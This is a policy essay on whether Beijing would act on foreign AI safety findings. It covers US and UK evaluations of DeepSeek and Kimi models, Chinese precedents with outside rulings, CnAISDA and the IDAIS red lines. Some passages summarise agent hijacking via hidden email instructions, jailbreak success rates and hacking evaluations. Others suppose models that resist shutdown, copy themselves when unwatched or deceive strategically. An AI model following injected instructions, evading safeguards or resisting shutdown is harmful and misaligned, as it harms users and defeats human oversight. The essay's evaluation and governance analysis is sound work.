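Some of CAISI's results concerned security. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads while it works, such as an email, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on leading American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. In jailbreaking, a user words a harmful request to get past the model's safety training. Using a common jailbreaking technique, CAISI got the DeepSeek model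 to respond to 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

These differences are large, and DeepSeek's users in any country would want to know about them. But CAISI's announcement would make it hard for a Chinese official to take them at face value. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, called the report an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that "American AI dominates". The evaluators also reported that DeepSeek's models performed worse and cost more to use, neither of which is a safety finding. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quotes Darin LaHood, a Republican congressman who hoped the report would win support for a bill to ban DeepSeek from government devices. NIST lists helping to "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards" among CAISI's tasks.

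CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Chinese rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", so a regulator in Beijing might see some of this output as complying with the law. By putting this finding in the same report as the hijacking results, CAISI gave Chinese officials an easy excuse to dismiss both.

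CAISI's later reports are more restrained. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST reported that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the best American models (CAISI, 2026). DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months.

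The evaluators took several steps that would help persuade a sceptic. They chose their benchmarks before seeing the results. They ran the model themselves on cloud-based chips with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that they had set the model up properly. They also reported, in DeepSeek's favour, that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

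The disagreement with DeepSeek came from the choice of tests. On a public set of hard science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek may have picked benchmarks that favored its model, or the model may have seen some public questions in training. Keeping a test private helps it stay useful, but it also meant that DeepSeek's engineers, who had the most reason to doubt the PortBench result, could not check it by repeating the test.

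In July 2026 the British institute (UK AISI) published its own comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The evaluators tested two Chinese open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. They gave the models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over. They concluded that the two models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

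The British evaluators treated open-weight models as a kind of technology, not as a Chinese threat. They described the models' benefits, such as privacy and lower cost, before warning that a developer can never withdraw a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. They acknowledged that they had probably slightly underestimated the models' abilities and that their results apply only to hacking.

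UK AISI also found DeepSeek V4-Pro five months behind on the 70 tasks, while CAISI found it eight months behind. Both may be right, since CAISI measured five subjects and UK AISI only one. But a treaty would need one answer, and these two friendly institutes reached different figures even though they tested the same model within a few months of each other.

UK AISI and CAISI then jointly tested a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and the institutes' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week later, before the company had made the weights public. One part of the test used 41 real vulnerabilities in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the simulated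 company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

The two institutes staffed this work jointly and named no Chinese partner. Their work shows how quickly institutes that trust each other can produce a shared finding, though these two called theirs preliminary and ran fewer tests than usual.

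All these findings are limited as evidence about a halt, because the evaluators reported that Chinese models were less capable than American ones. An institute looking for the most dangerous model at the time would have had to start with models made in California.

### What China answered and what it didn't

Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek appears to have replied publicly to CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek. The government, Moonshot and Z.ai do not appear to have replied to the later test results either. Concordia AI, which has an office in Beijing and follows Chinese AI safety policy closely, reviewed that autumn at length in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, without mentioning the report. CAISI published it on the eve of China's National Day holiday, which probably reduced the attention it received. Officials or engineers may still have discussed it privately.

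It's hard to know why Chinese officials stayed silent. They may have found the results embarrassing and not wanted to draw attention to them, or they may have thought an American press release didn't deserve an answer. Someone who held the refusal view might have expected them to denounce the tests on principle, but they did not.

Chinese officials responded much faster to the accusation that Chinese companies had copied American models. On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian responded the next day, when the two institutes also published their test of Kimi K3. He said that China's progress came from "self-reliance" and that China opposed "politicizing and instrumentalizing" technology (Gokce, 2026, *China says AI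 progress driven by 'self-reliance'*).

After senior American officials talked of investigations and sanctions, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of punishing Chinese companies on fabricated grounds. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* and notes that the ministry both denied the alleged copying and argued that the practice was widespread in both countries.

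When several US agencies issued a joint warning about distillation in September, China's commerce ministry replied that the country would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the ministry also accused Washington of a double standard. *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation* (KLKN-TV) reports that the foreign ministry told the United States to stop making unfounded accusations, but also said the two countries should cooperate more on AI.

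China probably reacted differently because CAISI's test results threatened nobody directly, while the distillation claims came with talk of sanctions. There was a similar threat in February 2025, when several governments were restricting the use of DeepSeek. Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines* (2025) reports that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by opposing "ideological lines" in technology. A halt determination would harm a Chinese company far more than most sanctions, so the angry replies about distillation are a better guide to Beijing's public reaction than its silence about the tests. They are still an imperfect guide, because Kratsios accused Moonshot of cheating and a halt determination need not accuse anybody.

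Chinese researchers had been finding similar faults themselves. In July 2025, two months before CAISI's report, CAICT, the think tank within the industry ministry, released safety results for 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), in the political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. CAICT also reported that when evaluators tried to provoke one Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, its rate of harmful output rose by 200%. Researchers at Peking University found that a short question about the distance between two paths in a tree could send DeepSeek's R1 into a chain of reasoning that didn't stop.

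So a Chinese state body will call Chinese models high risk, which counts against the idea that Chinese evaluators always protect their companies. But Ding notes that CAICT left the names out of most of its results. Its tests depend on companies taking part, and fewer would volunteer if CAICT embarrassed them in public. This suggests that, under a treaty, Beijing might find it easier to act on a finding that the institutes sent privately.

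### Rulings and inspections outside AI

China has a longer record of responding to outside findings on other subjects, including a territorial ruling, a trade ruling, three scientific investigations and a case involving an aircraft.

In 2013 the Philippines began an arbitration case against China over the South China Sea under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which China had ratified in 1996. The convention allows one member to take another to arbitration without its consent, and lets the tribunal decide whether it has jurisdiction. In 2006 China had used its right to opt out of cases on certain subjects, including sea boundaries. China argued that the Philippine case was really about sovereignty and boundaries, and refused to take part. The tribunal disagreed and went ahead.

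China could have appointed one of the five arbitrators and had a say in choosing three more. It declined, so the president of another court, a Japanese judge, appointed all four. In July 2016 the arbitrators ruled unanimously that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources across most of the South China Sea. The foreign ministry called the award "null and void". A day later the vice foreign minister, Liu Zhenmin, complained that none of the arbitrators came from Asia.

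Because China turned down a seat on the tribunal, the case can't show how it would have treated a ruling from one that excluded it. It does suggest that a seat matters little to Beijing when it expects to lose something valuable. Three months after the award, after the Philippine president had visited Beijing, China let Filipino fishermen return to a disputed reef where the tribunal had said they had a right to fish. Chinese officials never linked this to the award, and Chinese ships later shut the fishermen out again.

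China produced nearly all the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, and limited exports with quotas and duties. The United States, the European Union and Japan complained to the World Trade Organization in 2012. China argued that it was conserving a scarce resource and protecting health, but it lost in March 2014 and again on appeal that August.

When China joined the WTO in 2001, it promised to abolish almost all its export duties and accepted that the organisation's judges could rule against it. In 2014 the WTO's appeal body ruled against China's export duties and quotas on rare earths. A Chinese lawyer, Zhang Yuejiao, was then one of the body's seven members. China said it regretted the ruling but dropped the quotas in January 2015 and the duties that May, within the agreed deadline. It gave up little by complying, since it kept its limits on mining and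 brought in a new tax on production. In 2025 it restricted exports of some rare earths again, through licences that it justified on security grounds.

CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. Under the Montreal Protocol, which China joined in 1991, governments had agreed to end production of the gas by 2010. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again. A year later an international team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China.

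The environment ministry sent inspectors to foam factories and found some illegal use, but doubted that this could explain so much gas. It tightened enforcement anyway. By 2019 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to about their earlier level. China treated a foreign finding as evidence, disputed part of it, investigated through its own officials and stopped much of the activity. Of all the cases, this comes closest to the duty to test that a treaty might impose. Outsiders could tell that the enforcement had worked because they were still measuring the air.

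In early 2021, 17 Chinese and 17 foreign experts worked together in Wuhan to study the origins of Covid-19 for the World Health Organization (WHO). They judged it "extremely unlikely" that the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that every hypothesis remained open and that the foreign experts had struggled to get raw data. In July he proposed a second study, including audits of laboratories in the area of the first cases.

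Within a week Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan, saying it disregarded common sense and defied science. Under the WHO's rules, it can't send investigators into a member country that refuses them, so China could block the audit. The audit might have implicated a Chinese state laboratory in a pandemic that had killed millions of people. The WHO later set up a new expert group that included a Chinese scientist. In 2025 the WHO reported that China had still not supplied early genetic sequences and information about work at the Wuhan laboratories that the group needed.

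China refused to accept an international finding on the water from Fukushima, even though accepting it would have required little sacrifice. Japan planned to release treated water from its wrecked nuclear plant into the sea and asked the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to review the plan. The agency's task force had members from 11 countries, including a Chinese expert, Liu Senlin. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and would have a negligible effect on people and the environment. Liu said the agency had rushed the report and hadn't taken enough account of the experts' views.

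When Japan began releasing the water in August, China banned all Japanese seafood. In September 2024 the two governments agreed on extra sampling under the IAEA, with Chinese scientists taking part. Those samples showed nothing abnormal, and China began to lift the ban in June 2025. It effectively reimposed the ban that November during a quarrel with Japan over Taiwan.

China's seat on the task force had not ended the dispute, but samples taken by Chinese scientists helped to end it. However, the timing of the second ban suggests that the science mattered less than China's relations with Tokyo.

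A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, less than five months after another had crashed in Indonesia. China's aviation regulator grounded the model the next morning, citing similarities between the accidents. The US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines the same day that the aircraft was still airworthy, and grounded it only on 13 March.

Grounding the Boeing 737 MAX was expensive for Chinese airlines, which had nearly a hundred of the aircraft, more than any other country's airlines. But it also hurt Boeing while China was in a trade war with the United States. The Chinese regulator joined an international review of how the FAA had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The FAA cleared the redesigned aircraft in November 2020. China waited until December 2021, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023. China had agreements with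 the United States on accepting aircraft certificates but kept the right to decide for itself what was safe to fly.

The Chinese regulator was willing to ground a dangerous aircraft on early evidence, without waiting for the manufacturer's government to act. It was much slower to accept foreign assurances that the aircraft was safe, although the pandemic had reduced demand for planes, which may explain part of the delay. This case doesn't show whether the regulator would have been equally strict with a Chinese aircraft.

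### Whether a seat, consent or cost explains the pattern

| Case | Did China have a seat? | Had it agreed to the body's authority? | Cost of accepting | What China did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South China Sea award, 2016 | It declined one | Yes, according to the tribunal; no, according to Beijing | Very high | Rejected the award |
| WTO ruling on rare earths, 2014 | Yes, on the appeal body | Yes | Modest | Complied by the deadline |
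| CFC-11 findings, 2018–19 | In the treaty's meetings, but not on the team that traced the gas | Yes, to the ban | Low | Disputed the scale but acted |
| WHO plan for a second Covid-19 study, 2021 | Half the experts in the first study | Only in part; the WHO could not insist | High | Refused |
| IAEA report on Fukushima water, 2023 | Yes, one expert | No duty to follow the report | Low | Refused, then took part in sampling |
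| US clearance of the 737 MAX, 2020 | In a related review | No, it kept its own decision | Low | Cleared the aircraft a year later |

The table gives little support to the view that China's response depends mainly on whether its own experts took part. China had experts on the Fukushima task force and in the first Covid-19 study, and rejected the next step in both cases. It had no scientists on the team that traced CFC-11 to its factories, but it acted on the finding.

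How much China stood to lose by accepting a finding better explains its response. It rejected the two findings that would have been most damaging to accept and complied with two that would have done it little harm. But accepting the Fukushima report would also have done China little harm, and China refused it because refusing carried little risk and put pressure on Japan. Its response seems to depend on the balance between what Beijing loses by accepting a finding and what it gains by rejecting it, which is harder for an outsider to judge in advance.

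If Beijing is right that it never agreed to arbitrate the South China Sea dispute, then in every case China followed outside findings when it had clearly accepted the rules behind them, and otherwise decided for itself. If the tribunal was right, that case is an exception, because China had consented and then ignored the ruling when following it would have hurt its interests. It is also hard to tell whether China complied because it had consented or because it had little to lose, since governments tend to accept an outside judge on subjects where they expect to lose little. China's 2006 opt-out is an example.

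China may have complied when it had clearly agreed to the rules and had to give up little. That fits all six cases, but with so few cases and so much room for judgement, some simple rule probably would. The cases are also well-known disputes, and China's quiet compliance with outside findings rarely makes the news. They can disprove sweeping claims, such as that China never accepts an outsider's ruling or that a seat is enough to win it over, but they can't show how likely China would be to obey a halt determination. The United States has a similar record, having ignored the International Court of Justice's ruling on Nicaragua but withdrawn its steel tariffs after the World Trade Organization ruled against them.

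Exclusion may still matter a good deal to Chinese scientists, as opposed to their government. In March 2026 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, issued rules that would have barred researchers from Chinese institutions under US sanctions. Chinese scientific societies called for a boycott, and the organisers narrowed the rules within days. The societies wanted these researchers included, which suggests that the network could win some goodwill by inviting Chinese researchers. But attending a conference did not require them to give anything up, as accepting a halt would.

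China would have consented to a treaty by signing it, but a treaty would do much less to reduce what China had to give up in a halt. None of the six cases shows China obeying an outside finding that required a major sacrifice, whether or not it had agreed to the rules beforehand. The CFC-11 case is the most hopeful precedent, but there the ministry was closing small factories that were already breaking Chinese law. To halt the Shenzhen model, it would have to stop one of the country's leading companies from doing something the government had encouraged.

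## Who in China could accept a finding

If the network's institutes sent Beijing a halt determination about the Shenzhen model, the obvious recipient would be CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the safety institutes. Its leaders would understand the finding, and several know senior officials. But they couldn't order the company to stop, and they would need help even to test the model. Chinese regulators have power over companies, but their AI rules mostly cover services offered to the public, not training. A decision to stop a leading company's training run would probably have to come from the top of the Communist Party, several steps away from anyone whose job is to judge whether a model is dangerous.

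### What CnAISDA is

CnAISDA debuted publicly on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris AI summit. Six of its eight founding members are universities or research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Lab, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and the China Center for Information Industry Development, are think tanks within the industry ministry.

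*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces the idea of a Chinese institute to a small group of Chinese scholars who wanted a counterpart to the British and American ones. By the second half of 2024, several groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to be competing for the role, and some websites already claimed to represent a Chinese institute. The government avoided choosing among the groups by forming a network.

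The leading figures are well connected. Andrew Yao of Tsinghua is the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Xi has publicly praised his work. Xue Lan, also at Tsinghua, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Zeng Yi, whose proposal on mutual recognition came up earlier, sits on a national committee on AI governance. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, announced CnAISDA's launch in Paris, although its website doesn't list her.

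The body's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name puts safety before development and leaves out research. Singer and colleagues suggest that each version suits its audience, since the Chinese government wants to emphasise development at home. The word 安全 can also mean "security", which in China often includes control over political content. The organisers have also used different names. Fu called it a "Network" in English, while its Tsinghua hosts called it the "China AI Development and Safety Association" in the Institute for AI International Governance's account of the launch (2025).

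A difference between the English and Chinese versions of the founding document matters more for a halt. In the English, which Singer and colleagues reprint beside the Chinese, the members propose to "set early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might threaten human survival. In the Chinese, they propose early warning of such systems but don't mention thresholds, which a treaty needs to trigger a halt. In both versions they also want the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, but these would mostly apply after training.

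CnAISDA's main job is to represent China in discussions abroad. In July 2025 it hosted the first plenary session on AI safety at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. It also reissued safety commitments that 17 Chinese companies had signed in December 2024. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek had signed the original version but was absent from the new one.

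It appears to have done little in public over the following year. Then, on 18 July 2026, it organised a closed-door dialogue in Shanghai on testing frontier AI. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance described the event in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people came, including visitors from network members Britain, the United States, Singapore and South Korea. They discussed how countries might recognise one another's safety standards and what role AI safety institutions should play. Yao presented his team's latest tests and argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and evaluations that others can repeat.

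### How it compares with the British and American institutes

UK AISI is an office of Britain's technology ministry, and CAISI is an office of NIST, part of the US Commerce Department. In February 2025, DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a government office, though some of its members sit under ministries. An official from the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's powerful economic planning agency, has since confirmed that CnAISDA has government backing.

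Singer and colleagues report that Britain set up its institute with £50 million a year and over 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA still doesn't appear to have any staff or budget of its own, but its members have testers. The Shanghai AI Lab has used UK AISI's Inspect software to evaluate Chinese and foreign models for severe risks, including strategic deception, so British evaluators could probably repeat those tests fairly easily.

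Access to unreleased models is harder to replace. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a 2026 briefing on the US-China talks from an American think tank, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate their advanced models. An executive order in June 2026 also encouraged developers to give the government up to 30 days' access before release. CnAISDA appears to have good relations with Chinese laboratories, but Asia Society found no sign that its testers work as closely with them as CAISI's do with the companies above.

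| | CnAISDA | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Network of eight institutions with government backing | Part of a government department | Part of a government agency |
| Budget | None of its own as of October 2025 | £50 million a year at its founding | Up to $10 million for its predecessor in 2024 |
| Tests models | No, but several members do | Yes | Yes |
| Access to unreleased models | No known agreements | Voluntary, and vulnerable to US policy | Voluntary agreements with five companies |
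| Speaks for its government | Claims to represent China, but has no published mandate | On technical matters | On technical matters |
| Can order training to stop | No | No | No |

CnAISDA is the weakest of these bodies on almost every measure, but none of them has the power the treaty would need. CAISI can't even count on being allowed to publish. In June 2026, administration officials reportedly told it to pause its evaluation reports while they implemented the executive order, although a month later it published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British.

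Beijing sends government officials to official talks with Washington about AI. The foreign ministry led the Chinese delegation in Geneva in 2024, and according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the science and industry ministries, the NDRC and the internet regulator took part in support. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* notes that the leaders were diplomats, not technical experts. CnAISDA's experts might advise such a delegation, but nothing suggests that they could accept a finding on China's behalf.

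### A serious institution, a front or a circle of scholars

Observers disagree about whether CnAISDA is becoming a serious institution. Those who think it is point out that Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, so a network without its own laboratory isn't necessarily a sham. Singer and colleagues think it could eventually lead the government to build more capacity for monitoring catastrophic risks. Asia Society thinks official talks with the United States could push China to concentrate its testing in a smaller group of CnAISDA's members and give them more authority.

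Others see CnAISDA as mainly a diplomatic front. It launched in Paris, and in 2025 its website was only in English. In 2024 the Party leadership had called for a system to supervise AI safety, which many observers took as a hint that China would create an institute to test models at home. But AI Frontiers describes the result as "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Singer and colleagues think the government backs CnAISDA mostly because it wants a part in global discussions.

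CnAISDA also looks like a circle of scholars who knew one another, and many foreigners, long before they had a shared name. Fu Ying's Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua reported in June 2026 that it had held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. CnAISDA uses a Tsinghua address and phone number, and DigiChina found that its website initially listed ten experts but no director.

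These descriptions are more compatible than they sound. CnAISDA works like a circle of scholars, and the government probably supports it because it is useful abroad. The claim that it will become a serious institution is a prediction, and there has been little evidence since 2025. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the planned world AI organisation, now WAICO, would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety. That hasn't clearly happened, since CnAISDA was still claiming to represent China two days after governments signed WAICO's founding agreement. But the government hasn't publicly given CnAISDA money, staff or the right to test a company's unreleased model, any of which would be much better evidence that it is becoming a serious institution than another conference.

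Even a circle of scholars could help China treat a finding as evidence. In the earlier example, an official who saw a 30% chance that the foreign institute would raise the alarm regardless put the danger at 21% after hearing an alarm. If Yao's colleagues read the test logs and convinced the official that the evaluators had been honest, that figure would rise to 47% without further tests. They might manage this because they understand the tests and the official trusts them. Recognising the finding as valid, or halting because of it, would take someone with more authority.

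### The route to a halt

Nobody has sent China a halt determination, so the route has to be pieced together from what each body does. If the network's institutes wrote to CnAISDA about the Shenzhen model, it might look like this:

1. CnAISDA asks a member that can test models, such as CAICT or the Shanghai AI Lab, to check the finding.
2. The testers persuade the company to let them examine a model that it is still training.
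3. They report the result to the industry ministry or to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which also takes the lead on AI.
4. Those officials consult the NDRC, the science and foreign ministries, and the security services.
5. The State Council or the Party leadership decides whether to halt.
6. A ministry or regulator orders the company to stop and checks that it has.

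The warning could stall at any point. The company might refuse at step 2, since even CAICT's regular safety assessments depend on companies registering for them. Of the agencies consulted at step 4, the industry ministry and the NDRC want Chinese AI to grow, while the security services might worry more about foreigners learning what the model can do. Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who can evaluate a frontier model aren't the ones with political power.

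Each handover makes the warning less likely to lead to an order. As a rough illustration, if the warning had an 80% chance of getting through each of the five handovers between these steps, it would lead to an order only about 33% of the time, even if nobody wanted to suppress it. With two handovers, the chance would be 64%.

A finding could reach the top leadership by a shorter route through the CAC. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, also runs the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above the CAC. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top decision-making group, holds a position on that commission too. Asia Society expects warnings about AI that come through the CAC to reach the top leadership quickly. But Zhuang is also a deputy head of the Party's propaganda department, and his agency has spent years policing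 what AI systems tell the public, so his officials might not see at once why a model copying itself to an outside server was urgent.

Washington could also give a finding directly to He Lifeng, the vice premier who already leads the AI dialogue. He keeps some influence in the NDRC, but his main responsibilities are finance and trade, and Asia Society warns that China's negotiators may not control the institutions that matter most. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees technology policy and helps coordinate the state's major AI programmes, so he would weigh a halt against his own projects. The armed forces follow commercial AI through separate channels and could object without foreigners knowing.

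The choice of recipient matters because CnAISDA's experts would read a finding but might struggle to get it acted on, while He is powerful but would immediately need experts to explain it. The institutes could avoid both problems by sending the finding to CnAISDA and He at the same time.

### Powers to suspend a model

Chinese regulators can already suspend public AI services. Under interim rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Regulators can suspend the service if the company breaks the rules and refuses to correct the problem, or if the case is serious. The CAC has used similar powers against large companies. In July 2021, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed its shares in New York, the CAC ordered app stores to remove its app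 over the handling of personal data. The app returned about eighteen months later.

The 2023 rules don't address dangerous training runs. They exempt companies and research institutions that develop generative AI but don't offer it to the public in China. Providers must train on lawfully sourced data and respect copyright and privacy, but the company in Shenzhen could follow these rules and still train a model that resisted being switched off.

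Among existing laws, the Data Security Law of 2021 may come closest to authorizing a halt. It lets the government review any handling of data that might affect national security, and companies can't appeal the decision. Training a model involves handling a lot of data, so a determined official could argue that the law applies. But its drafters were thinking about data leaks and foreign access, and no regulator is known to have used it to stop a training run.

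Newer measures haven't filled the gap. China's 2025 revision of its Cybersecurity Law added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China. The country's AI Safety Governance Framework covers the risk of losing control and grades risks by severity, but Geopolitechs describes its first version as more of a toolbox than a binding law. By September 2026 the standards committee had reached version 3.0. The binding rules still tend to concern services. For example, Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that regulators banned AI partners for minors in 2026.

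In practice, the authorities have responded to alarming AI by issuing advice. In March 2026, China's cybersecurity emergency team warned that attackers could trick OpenClaw, a popular AI agent, into leaking data. A week later, the Ministry of State Security issued its own "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", named after Chinese users' nickname for the agent. Posts about the manual drew over a million views on one social network, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Companies have also held back models on their own initiative. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai announced it would delay releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The delay gave the company time to strengthen its safeguards, but it had already finished training the model.

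The Party wouldn't necessarily need a specific law to order a halt. In November 2020 Chinese regulators halted the stock market debut of Ant Group, a financial technology company, two days before trading was due to begin. It would have been the largest share sale in history. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Xi had made the decision himself. If the leadership wanted the Shenzhen company to stop training, a meeting with its executives would probably be enough.

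The treaty's main problem in China is that nobody is required to stop a company, although the leaders could. An informal order can arrive overnight, but only if the leaders want to give it. They could also withdraw it quietly, and foreign governments might never know. A law requiring a named agency to suspend training after a confirmed finding would take longer to create, but other countries could rely on it much more easily.

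Such a law is possible. In July 2026, Xi called for "laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems" for AI, in a passage that MIRI quotes. The Politburo had asked for similar monitoring and response systems in April 2025. Chinese experts have drafted AI laws, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered in October 2026, but no binding rule on dangerous training runs has followed yet.

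The United States has the same gap. CAISI can't license models or control their release, and developers take part in the June 2026 testing scheme voluntarily. The Commerce Department has used export control rules to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, but those rules don't govern whether a company may train a model.

### Whether the regulator has to be independent

Some treaty proposals, such as *A Narrow Path* from the campaign group ControlAI, call for a national regulator free of political control. The Observatory asks for less, mainly that the institutes be independent of the companies that build AI. China is unlikely to provide a regulator that could defy the Party, so some critics of the treaty proposals would instead ask for a competent regulator whose work outsiders can check. They cite China's civil nuclear industry as a model.

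A regulator can know whether a reactor is safe without being free to criticise the government. China's National Nuclear Safety Administration sits inside the environment ministry and answers to the Party, but it has overseen the construction of dozens of reactors without a major accident, and it invited IAEA teams to review its work in 2010 and 2016.

American institutes aren't very independent either. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic, according to Asia Society. A treaty that required politically independent institutes might therefore exclude both of the countries it most needs.

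The nuclear example is weaker than it first appears, though. IAEA reviewers visit the Chinese regulator by invitation. As a recognised nuclear weapons state, China also chooses which civilian sites to offer for the agency's inspections, which check for diversion of nuclear material, not reactor safety. And a nuclear regulator rarely has to defy its government to prevent an accident, because the government doesn't want one either. Halting an AI project would require the regulator to act independently when the government most wanted the project to continue.

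The State Council's response to the Fukushima accident in Japan is a better precedent from the same industry. On 16 March 2011, five days after the accident began, it suspended approvals for new nuclear plants and ordered safety checks at existing ones. China was then building more reactors than any other country, and the State Council didn't resume approvals until October 2012. Political leaders stopped part of an industry they had been promoting, without an independent regulator or an international ruling. But everyone could see what had happened in Japan, whereas leaders would have to act on a halt determination before any disaster. In 2011 they also let most construction already under way continue, which in AI would mean letting the Shenzhen company finish its training run and forbidding the next one.

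The two sides could at least measure each other's competence. Suppose each institute sent the other 20 small models, ten with a planted fault, such as a tendency to copy themselves when nobody seemed to be watching. An institute that caught eight of the ten faulty models and wrongly flagged one of the ten sound ones would match the error rates in the earlier examples. Neither side would have to reveal its best models, and the exercise could begin long before a treaty.

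It would show whether Chinese evaluators could find a dangerous model, but not whether they would report one if doing so would hurt a national champion, or whether anyone would act on the report. To secure reporting and action, the treaty would have to require specific duties instead of independence. Each government could name the institution that would test a model after a foreign warning, the official who would receive the result, and the law under which that official could stop the training. China could probably name the institution and the official fairly quickly, but neither China nor the United States yet has a law written for that purpose.

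## Whether Chinese scientists and officials see loss of control as a reason to halt

China's leaders could stop a training run without a new law, so it matters a lot whether they fear what a model might do. Some of the country's most eminent computer scientists do fear this. Since 2023 they have signed five joint statements with Western colleagues at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), and in the earliest they asked for something close to the treaty's halt. Chinese officials now use some of the same language but haven't asked anyone to stop training.

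### What the scientists signed

Andrew Yao of Tsinghua convened the first dialogue in October 2023 with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research. They met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the Bletchley summit. CHAI, a Berkeley research centre that helped organise the meeting, published their statement in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023).

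The signatories wanted governments to define red lines. Any system that crossed one would have to be shut down immediately, along with every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to convince regulators, both during training and before release, that their models would not cross the lines. This is close to the Observatory's 2024 outline, which also puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the scientists had not yet named any red lines, and they meant each country's own regulators.

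The Chinese text is slightly firmer than the English. In English, developers "should demonstrate" safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while in Chinese they must (必须) prove it to obtain the regulators' approval. So in the Chinese version, Yao and his Chinese colleagues endorsed something like a licence for training.

They named the lines in Beijing in March 2024. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories agreed that no AI system should:

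- be capable of copying or improving itself unless people have expressly approved it and helped
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons
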